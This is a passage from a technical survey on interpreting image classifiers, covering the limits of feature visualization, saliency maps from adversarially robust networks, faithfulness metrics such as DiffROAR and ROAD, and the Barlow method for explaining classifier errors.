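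A visualization that passes this test could still mislead someone debugging a model. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which every cow stands on grass. A unit may respond only to the grass while its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. The picture would pass because the network would process it much as it processes a photograph, but a person would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

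### What the highest point of a function reveals

A visualization shows the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and sometimes also the input at which it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this reveals little about the activation at inputs in between. For example, a unit with a single input x might have its lowest activation at x = 0 and its highest at x = 1. The activation could stay at its minimum until x = ½ and then climb, or it could reach its maximum by x = ½ and stay there. Both functions have the same extreme points and values, so someone who knows only those cannot tell whether the activation at x = ½ is at its minimum or its maximum.

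The general theorem covers any rule D for turning the visualization Φ into predictions. For every function f in a broad class there is another function f′ in the class with the same visualization, for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range:

$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A person could do as well by ignoring the picture and always guessing the midpoint. The theorem holds for neural networks in general and for functions that only rise or only fall. Even for convex functions, which bend in only one direction, the largest error is at least a quarter of the range.

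One exception bears on robust networks. A function's *Lipschitz constant* L is the steepest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, and a lower L goes with greater robustness. If L is known and small enough, the visualization does constrain the function. But the researchers' proof, which they write out for a single input, shows that the impossibility remains whenever

$$2\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) \le L\,|x_{\max} - x_{\min}|$$

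To escape it, a function must always be less than twice as steep as the straight line from its lowest point to its highest. Adversarial training pushes in that direction, but a unit deep inside a ResNet-50 seems unlikely to come that close to a straight line.

These worst-case results establish that misleading functions exist and are simple, but they don't show that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to tell in advance whether a unit is misleading. They also found what they call preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people did better on those for which the search direction turned less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores). Another measure of straightness, taken over the whole path, showed no such relation.

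### Testing the pictures on people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured what people can predict from such pictures. It compared nine image models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, and sampled 84 units at random from each model's layers.

Participants saw two photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. Nine reference images with high activation appeared on one side and nine with low activation on the other. The reference images were feature visualizations in one version of the task and more ImageNet photographs in the other. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The researchers recruited experienced online workers, excluded those who failed attention checks, and had 30 different people judge each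 unit.

To keep the comparison between models fair, the researchers tuned the search for each unit separately. It ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients became small. Another term in the objective made the nine pictures differ from one another, so that they would show all of a unit's triggers if it had several unrelated ones. The program gave this term the largest weight at which every picture still activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph did.

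When the reference images were visualizations, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, a statistically significant difference. People also did better on the robust network than on every other model tested with visualizations except GoogLeNet. The ResNet-50 comparison supports what Engstrom and colleagues saw by eye, and it is stronger evidence because the architecture was the same and the judges had no stake in the result.

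Photographs were still far more helpful than visualizations for every model, including the robust one. People scored about 80 per cent with photographs on all nine models, and most differences between models were not significant. These results suggest that someone with time to look at only one kind of image is better off with the photographs that activate a unit most. Finding them also takes almost no computing time, whereas a batch of visualizations took between two and ninety minutes on a graphics card.

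This verdict may not carry over to debugging, because participants can succeed at the task by using any cue that occurs alongside the unit's real trigger. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would mostly show birds, which makes it hard to tell feathers from beaks, claws or blue sky. A participant who believed that the unit detects birds would still choose the right photograph nearly every time, but debugging requires knowing that it responds to feathers. Optimized pictures are useful because they can, at best, show the trigger without the things that usually appear with it.

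The experiment also differs from the plain search because it regularized its visualizations with random jitter and rotation, even on the robust network, and took its units from layers throughout each network. Few of those units would therefore have been near the representation that debugging methods use. No one has run a comparable test in which people predict the coordinates of a robust representation from unregularized pictures.

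People seem to understand only the extremes of a unit's behaviour, whether they see photographs or visualizations as references. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, but had people choose between photographs at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with visualizations. They did not run this harder version on the robust network. A classifier makes most of its decisions on moderate activations, so correctly naming what activates a unit most may not explain what the unit contributes on an ordinary image.

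The approach also assumes that single units are the right things to look at. People's better-than-chance scores suggest that this is at least partly right, but Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that networks may also spread a feature over many units. One later debugging method therefore visualizes weighted combinations of coordinates, called neural PCA components.

### Is robustness still needed for readable pictures?

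Feature visualization can also work well without robust training. In the human test, the robust ResNet-50 did not significantly outperform GoogLeNet, a standard network. This may be because researchers had spent years developing and tuning the usual regularization on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each model but left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

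Newer methods aim to produce readable pictures from other standard networks without adversarial training. Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), from 2023, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over natural photographs and optimizes only how the frequencies line up. Direct Ascent Synthesis, from 2025, builds the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions and optimizes them together to reduce fine-grained noise.

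The earlier objection to priors also applies to these two methods, since both impose one. It applies with less force because a fixed set of frequency strengths contributes much less to the picture than a trained image generator does. Still, better-looking pictures are not necessarily more faithful. Geirhos and colleagues propose testing any new visualization method with their comparison of processing paths.

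If the network in use is robust, plain search is clearly preferable. If it is a standard network, regularized pictures of it avoid the question of whether a robust network shares its faults. As methods for standard networks improve, there is less reason to turn to a robust network just for clearer images.

The case for robust features is stronger when a debugging method needs more than a picture. With a robust network, a small step along the gradient from a real photograph makes a visible and meaningful change, and feature manipulation relies on this. Constraining an image's overall statistics does not make the network's response to small changes any more meaningful.

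### Simple features and small circuits

If the pictures are right and each coordinate of a robust network responds to something simple, we might expect the computation producing those coordinates to be simpler too. A test of this idea in a language model, published in September 2026, had mixed results.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) began with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. He continued training one copy normally and others adversarially, on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the attack altered the vectors that represent them inside the model. He then compared the normal copy with the most robust adversarially trained copy that passed his checks. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave the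 keys to" with the right name, which both copies could do more than 99 per cent of the time.

The robust model's internal activations were simpler by two measures. Both use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With dictionaries of equal size, the autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65 per cent less error than the standard model's. The robust model also had fewer dictionary features active at the relevant words, 1,196 compared with 1,612.

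To measure the size of the computation, Elimadi looked for the *circuit* behind the behaviour, meaning the connections between the model's components that suffice to produce it. He ranked all 32,491 connections by their estimated effect and kept the top k. He set the rest to the values they take when the two names in the sentence are swapped. If Y is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

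$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the k connections reproduce the full model's preference. The number of connections needed depended on how much of the behaviour they had to reproduce:

| Faithfulness reached | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
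| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Up to 85 per cent, the robust model's circuit was no smaller despite its simpler features, and at 70 per cent it was larger. Above 85 per cent, the robust model needed far fewer connections, a quarter as many at 90 per cent and an eighth as many at 95. Elimadi does not regard anything below 85 per cent as a proper circuit, so by his standard the robust model never needs more connections for one. Where the two models tied, there may still be smaller differences that he missed, because he tried only certain, widely spaced values of k.

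The advantage at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in the other three robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair of models trained on different text. However, the evidence for it comes from one task in one small model. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model performed worse than the standard one, so he does not count its smaller circuit there as evidence.

The result applies to image classifiers only by analogy, since nobody has run the same comparison on a robust ResNet-50. Still, it suggests that a coordinate with a readable picture doesn't necessarily have a simple explanation. Explaining how the network computes the coordinate may require a large part of the network, and the size of that part depends on how exact the explanation has to be.

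## Saliency maps from robust networks

A feature visualization shows what a coordinate responds to in general, whereas a saliency map concerns one photograph. The simplest saliency map plots the gradient with respect to the pixels and needs no search.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels for MNIST (a set of small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients. The maps of standard networks look like static, while those of robust networks follow edges and other visible parts of the object. Later papers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*. Tsipras and colleagues describe these experiments as only exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, points out that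 claims about robust networks' alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualizations.

An artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues helps to show that a saliency map can look like static and still be correct. The label y is +1 or −1. One input, x₁, equals y 95 per cent of the time, and each of d weaker inputs follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one weak input predicts the label about 51 per cent of the time, but their average predicts it about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses the average has a gradient spread evenly over 10,000 inputs. An attacker who can change each input by 0.06 can move the mean of every weak input to −0.03y, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to about 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95 per cent accuracy under the same attack, and its saliency map is a single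 bright spot.

Both classifiers are linear, so both maps are exactly right. The first map is diffuse because its classifier uses the whole input. The noise in a standard network's map may likewise accurately reflect the network's dependence on many weak patterns, as the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues would suggest.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the clearer maps geometrically. They define a classifier's robustness at an image x as the distance ρ(x) from x to the nearest input that gets a different label. Take a linear classifier with two classes that predicts the sign of ⟨x,w⟩, the sum of the pixel values weighted by w. Then

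$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,w\rangle|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between x and w. But w is also the gradient of the score, and therefore the saliency map. Since the length of x is fixed, the only way to move the boundary further from x is to turn w towards x (or directly away from it), which makes the map look more like the image.

Here are two classifiers applied to an "image" of two pixels, x = (2, 1):

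| w | ⟨x,w⟩ | ‖w‖ | Distance to the boundary | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.89 |
| (1, −1.5) | 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With the second classifier, changing the image to about (1.85, 1.23) is enough to reach the boundary.

A constant term weakens the link. If the classifier predicts the sign of ⟨x,w⟩ + b, the distance becomes |⟨x,w⟩ + b|/‖w‖. Adding b = 5 to the second classifier raises its distance from 0.28 to 3.05 but does not change the gradient, so the map stays the same.

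Most image classifiers are built from pieces that are linear apart from such constants. For these networks, Etmann and colleagues show that each logit splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{logit}_c(x)=\langle x,\nabla_x \text{logit}_c(x)\rangle+\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_c(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The b_k are the bias terms of all the layers. In a network without biases, the second part is zero and robustness again equals alignment. This equality requires estimating the distance as if the network were linear around x, and taking the gradient of the difference between the highest logit and its closest competitor. In ordinary networks, the second part can be large.

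To test how well the link holds, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven levels of robustness and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST. They made the networks more robust by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial training. The median alignment between image and saliency map rose steadily with the median distance to the decision boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

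The two datasets differed more within a single network. On MNIST, the images furthest from the decision boundary also had the best-aligned maps, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet classifiers being far from linear. In their upper bound on robustness, the share due to alignment grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust, so the penalty may also have made the networks closer to linear. The explanation therefore fits averages over many photographs, but one cannot infer from a network's robustness on a single photograph that the photograph's map will be well aligned.

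Alignment is also an odd measure of how good an explanation is. A map identical to the photograph would get the highest possible score but reveal nothing about which part the network used. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability. The measure also depends on the colour encoding. Where pixels are zero, as in the background of a digit, the map's values don't affect the inner product.

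### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the network being nearly linear. Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static, and the paper assumes that natural images occupy a thin curved surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all combinations. Any small change u to a natural image then has a part along the surface, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, and a part u_off at right angles to the surface, such as added speckle.

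They call a network *off-manifold robust* if the second part has little effect on its output f compared with the whole change, meaning that this ratio is small:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2}$$

For very small changes, f(x+u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x)·u. If u is random noise of equal strength in every direction, the noise level cancels and the ratio becomes

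$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The share of the gradient that points off the surface formed by natural images reflects the network's sensitivity to changes that lead away from them. A network that ignores such changes must therefore have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface, and the reverse also holds. Plotted as a picture, such a gradient shows a change that could occur between two real photographs, which is presumably why people recognize it.

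It is less obvious why robust training should have this effect, since the usual methods restrain the network's response equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues, who admit that they have no rigorous proof, argue that this restraint raises the training loss more in some directions than in others. A network has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell classes apart, so suppressing those responses raises the loss. Suppressing its response to other changes does not, because no training images differ in that way. This argument does not fit easily with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Those features predict labels on real photographs, so a network that stops using them loses accuracy.

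The experimental evidence is better. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to many levels of robustness by several methods. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much the output changed when they added noise along the surface or at right angles to it. As they increased the strength of robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

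| Regime | Response to noise off the surface | Response to noise along it | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Strong | High | Clearest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falls steeply | Less clear |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with perfect knowledge of how the images arise. To measure clarity, the researchers used LPIPS to compare each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) would change the picture to make it more typical. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell. They saw the same decline on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Training a robust network with a larger perturbation budget therefore does not always produce clearer saliency maps.

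The theory also applies to spurious cues. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a *distractor*, which is statistically independent of the label, and a *signal*, which is the rest. They prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies entirely within the signal, and they suppose that robust networks come close to this. To test this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

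By this definition, the fingers beside a band aid are signal because they help predict the label. A good robust network's saliency map should highlight them, which is useful for debugging, but it won't distinguish them from the adhesive strip. In a dataset with many varied classes, there may be no distractors, since almost any background gives some hint about the class. Srinivas and colleagues concede that even the best classifier's gradient could then highlight everything.

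### Whether the brightest pixels matter most

Neither explanation establishes that a clear map is faithful. People who use saliency maps generally assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a procedure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network, and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
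2. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep only the top k per cent of each image's pixels and set the others to zero. In the other, keep only the bottom k per cent.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{top }k}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }k}$$

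If the new networks score 80 per cent on the top pixels and 60 per cent on the bottom ones, DiffROAR is 20 percentage points and the ranking is informative. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful. Without retraining, a network that has seen only whole photographs may fail on masked ones simply because they look strange.

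Shah and colleagues ran the test on four datasets: house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. They used simple fully connected networks for the first two and ResNets for the others, varied k from 5 to 100 per cent, and averaged five runs per setting. Standard networks gave mixed results. Their DiffROAR was positive on house numbers at every k below 100 per cent, but Shah and colleagues conclude that overall, standard networks can grossly violate the assumption. Robust networks satisfied it consistently, whether they were trained with the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm.

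However, DiffROAR measures how much the selected pixels help a *new* network learn the label, rather than examining the original network directly. The original may have ignored some informative pixels, and the outline of the masked area might reveal the class. Shah and colleagues accept that the test cannot be conclusive on real photographs, because nobody knows which features the network has learned.

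They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every class. A faithful map should highlight the digit and leave the square dark.

The saliency maps of a standard ResNet-18 and a standard fully connected network highlighted both blocks. The maps of robust versions of these networks, trained with ℓ2 budgets of 2 and 4 respectively, highlighted only the digit.

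Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' error *feature leakage*, meaning that the map of one image highlights places where useful features occur in other images. They prove that it happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the dataset. A linear classifier is the simplest example, because its gradient is the same for every image. If digits can appear in either block, the classifier needs weights in both, so its map highlights both blocks for every image.

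The standard gradient correctly indicates that the score would change if someone drew part of a digit over the square, but the square did not contribute to this prediction. Robust training probably removes the leakage because sensitivity in the empty block doesn't help the classifier and gives an attacker something to exploit.

Leakage would cause false alarms in debugging. If bird feeders often hang in the upper left corner of hummingbird photographs, a standard network's map might highlight that corner even in a photograph with no feeder. This seems less likely with a robust network, although BlockMNIST is far simpler than ImageNet.

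### Maps that the predictions do not determine

There is a separate problem with maps drawn from logits, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) raise in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier normally turns its logits s_c into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^{g(x)} appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇s_c to ∇s_c + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, ∇g can be almost any picture at a given image. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions with the same confidence and still have completely different saliency maps computed from their logits.

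One can avoid this by using a quantity in which the shared term g cancels, such as the loss or the difference between two logits. Etmann and colleagues analysed the difference between logits for a related reason: a single score need not carry information about the decision. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, so g cannot be the source of their clear maps. Shah and colleagues repeated their tests with loss gradients and got the same results.

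The shared term matters more for the claim that clear gradients reflect natural images. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the log probability of a class is

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The first term on the right is the direction that makes x more typical of its class. The second is the direction that makes x more typical of images in general, and a classifier's predictions depend only on the difference between the two. Srinivas and colleagues measured clarity by comparing gradients with an estimate of the first term alone, because they had no access to the best possible classifier. A map could score well on that measure by reflecting what images look like in general, which doesn't help separate one class from another. Their measure shows that robust gradients resemble natural images, but a test such as BlockMNIST is needed to show that the gradients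 highlight the right pixels.

### Sparsity, stability and faithfulness

Newer work measures several properties of the maps at once. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared standard and robust networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used four measures, averaged over 1,000 test images that all the networks classified correctly:

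- The *Gini index* measures sparsity. It is 0 if all pixels have equal importance and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it.
- *Structural similarity* (SSIM) measures stability under changes to the input. It compares the map of an image with the map of a noisy copy that gets the same prediction.
- *Relative output stability* (ROS) measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, in the worst case found nearby. Lower values are better.
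- *ROAD* measures faithfulness. It removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, fills the gaps with plausible values and records how far the output drops. A larger drop suggests that the map found pixels the network really uses.

They also tried a third kind of network, which they trained adversarially with an extra step that blurs the activations after the first block. The blurring is meant to suppress abrupt changes inside the network that make the gradient fluctuate. For plain gradient maps, the results were:

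| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
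| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser and, as measured by SSIM, more stable when the researchers added noise to the image. It also worsened relative output stability (ROS) on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues consider this a real drawback of robustness, because the explanation can change noticeably when the logits hardly change.

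The definition of ROS suggests some caution about that conclusion:

$$\text{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min})}$$

Here φ is the map, z is the vector of logits, x′ ranges over nearby images with the same prediction, and ε_min prevents division by zero. Adversarial training tends to make the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator. If a map changes half as much as before but the logits change a quarter as much, ROS doubles even though the map has become steadier. The numerator divides the change in each pixel of the map by that pixel's original value, so pixels close to zero can dominate it, and sparse maps have many such pixels. Robustness and sparsity themselves may therefore explain part of the worse score.

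Gaussian smoothing improved ROS, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and the plain gradient maps still scored worse than the standard network's on all three datasets. With a median filter instead, they scored better than the standard network's on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette.

The ROAD scores, which matter most for judging faithfulness, barely differ between standard and robust networks with plain gradients. With *integrated gradients*, a method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but lowered it slightly on Fashion-MNIST. Comparisons between networks are rough because the size of the drop also depends on each network's initial confidence and how well it handles missing pixels. The robust ImageNette network also performed poorly. It correctly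 classified only 12.2 per cent of attacked images and 70.8 per cent of unaltered ones, compared with 96.3 per cent of unaltered images for the standard network.

People's confidence rose much more than the ROAD scores did. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that the map led them to trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for the standard network, 3.08 for the robust one and 3.14 with smoothing. On the same datasets, the robust network's ROAD score was 0.01 lower on one and 0.03 higher on the other. The students rated how convincing the maps were but were not asked to find faults in them. Clearer maps could therefore lead people to trust a network more without helping them judge it better.

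Adversarial training does not make saliency maps sparser on every dataset. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for American and German traffic signs. The study shares two authors with the previous one. With a budget of 0.01, adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs, depending on the type of map, and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on the German ones. A budget of 0.1 made the maps of American signs look cleaner but still did not raise the index, and accuracy fell from 97 to 93 per cent.

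Suwal and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the signs is responsible. That seems doubtful, because adversarial training increased sparsity most on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are also tiny. The budget cannot be the whole explanation either, given the result at 0.1. Nobody can yet predict whether adversarial training will make a given classifier's maps sparser.

The same study proposes *pruning*, which removes the least important 10 to 20 per cent of a network's weights, as an alternative that needs less computation. The researchers found that the pruned networks' maps looked clearer, but the Gini index mostly stayed the same, and fell by more than 0.2 for one method of pruning before training. Pruning did better on faithfulness, as accuracy generally fell faster for pruned networks than for standard or robust ones when ROAD removed the highest-ranked pixels. An exception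 was a ResNet-18 on the American signs, where the plain gradients of the robust network gave the sharpest fall until half the pixels were gone. That network was also much less accurate than the standard one, at 84.2 against 98.3 per cent.

Pruning has another advantage for debugging a standard network, because pruning after training, without retraining, leaves the remaining weights unchanged, whereas adversarial training changes the weights throughout.

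### Cues that nobody suspects

Even a faithful saliency map helps only if the person looking at it notices the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in training data, so that they knew which cues the resulting networks relied on. They then tested whether explanations, including saliency maps, would reveal those cues to a user who did not know what to look for. They found the methods ineffective, especially for cues without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods could also suggest that a network used a spurious cue when it did not.

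Part of the difficulty is that a saliency map shows only locations, and a blurred background has no particular location. Even when the map highlights a compact region, such as a bird's throat, it doesn't show whether the network responds to the colour, the texture or the outline. A user who already suspects the colour can check by changing it, but wouldn't get that idea from the map alone. To address this, debugging methods built on robust networks replace the map of the whole output with a heatmap for one neural feature, shown next to pictures of what that feature responds to.

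## The Barlow method for explaining a classifier's errors

Someone who doesn't know which cue to suspect can look for what a classifier's misclassified photographs have in common. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method called *Barlow*, after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow. Earlier methods needed people to describe every photograph first, for example as "rainy" or "low light", which is expensive, and a network may depend on attributes that nobody thought to list. Barlow instead uses the neural features of a robust network as the descriptions.

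The method needs two networks. The inspected network can be any classifier, and Barlow uses only its right and wrong answers. The features come from a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The procedure is:

1. Run every photograph through the robust network and record its 2,048 neural features.
2. Group the photographs by class, using either the true label or the inspected network's prediction. In the label group for "goldfish", the errors are goldfish that the network missed. In the prediction group, they are other things that it called goldfish.
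3. Mark each photograph in the group as a success or a failure of the inspected network, and keep the 20 features that have the most mutual information with this mark.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts failure from those 20 features. Each branching compares one feature with a threshold, and the tree has a depth of at most 3.
5. Report the leaves (the groups of photographs at the ends of the branches) that have a high error rate and contain a large share of the errors.
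6. Show people pictures of each feature on which the tree splits.

Mutual information measures how much a feature F reduces the uncertainty about whether the network fails, E:

$$I(F;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid F)$$

Here H is the entropy, which is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. Singla and colleagues keep the trees small because people can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once.

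### Heatmaps and feature attacks

Barlow shows users the photographs that most activate a feature, with a heatmap and a feature attack for each. The photographs alone are often ambiguous. In one example, they all showed sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps covered the ground.

Making a heatmap takes no optimization. Just before the representation, a ResNet-50 has a grid of activations for each neural feature, 7 by 7 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The network averages the grid to get the feature's value. The heatmap is the chosen feature's grid, with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it.

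The heatmap therefore shows exactly which grid positions contributed to the feature's value. It shows the contributing pixels less exactly, because each position also depends on parts of the photograph outside its own square. The rescaling also hides how active the feature is overall, so a weak response can look as bright as a strong one.

For one feature, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. To help interpret the feature, Singla and colleagues used a feature attack, which searches for changes to a real photograph that strengthen a chosen feature. They ran 500 gradient steps of length 1, with a cap on the total change too high to have any effect. The attack exaggerated the limbs and tail against a green background, which suggested that the feature responds to those.

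### Scoring a tree, with purses as the example

The *error rate* ER(C) of a group of photographs C within a larger set S is the share of C that the inspected network misclassifies. The *error coverage* EC(C) is the share of all errors in S that fall in C. The *base error rate* BER is the error rate of S. A useful leaf needs both a high error rate and high coverage, since a leaf with only three photographs, all misclassified, would account for very few of the errors.

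The *average leaf error rate* (ALER) combines the two:

$$\text{ALER}(T)=\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{leaves}(T)}\text{ER}(C_l)\times\text{EC}(C_l)$$

Every error falls in exactly one leaf, so the error coverages add up to 1. (The paper mistakenly says that the error rates do.) ALER is therefore the average of the leaves' error rates, weighted by error coverage, and some leaf must have an error rate at least as high as ALER.

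For photographs with the label "purse", a standard ResNet-50 has a base error rate of 0.3085. The tree has a single split, on a feature that the heatmaps and feature attacks connect with buckles. The published figures match a class of 1,300 photographs with 401 errors, divided like this:

| Leaf | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 0.4179 | 0.6409 |
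| Buckle feature at or above 0.3641 | 685 | 144 | 0.2102 | 0.3591 |

From these figures,

$$\text{ALER}=0.4179\times0.6409+0.2102\times0.3591\approx0.343$$

The tree therefore adds 0.035 to the base rate. The network is twice as likely to miss a purse when the buckle feature is weak, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

Still, the split explains only a small part of the errors, removing 0.037 of the 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether the network will misclassify a given purse. Neither leaf has an error rate above one half, so the tree would predict success for every purse. Singla and colleagues designed ALER for this situation because they want to describe where errors concentrate rather than to predict failures.

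They judge trees by ALER − BER. A little algebra shows that this equals the variance of the leaf error rates across photographs, divided by the base error rate:

$$\text{ALER}-\text{BER}=\frac{\text{Var}(\text{ER})}{\text{BER}}$$

So the score can never be negative, and dividing a leaf further can never lower it. Singla and colleagues report that deeper trees score significantly better, but this was nearly guaranteed on the photographs used to fit the tree. Testing the trees on new photographs would show how much of the gain is real.

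### What the trees turned up

Other single-split trees for the same standard ResNet-50 gave the following results. The feature descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of the pictures.

| Group | Condition | Base error | Error in the leaf | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "monastery" | Little greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |
| Label "maillot" (a swimsuit) | Water present | 65.9% | 75.6% | 48.2% |
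| Label "tiger cat" | No close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| Label "hog" | No pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Label "baseball" | No stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% |
| Prediction "Rhodesian ridgeback" | No dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% |

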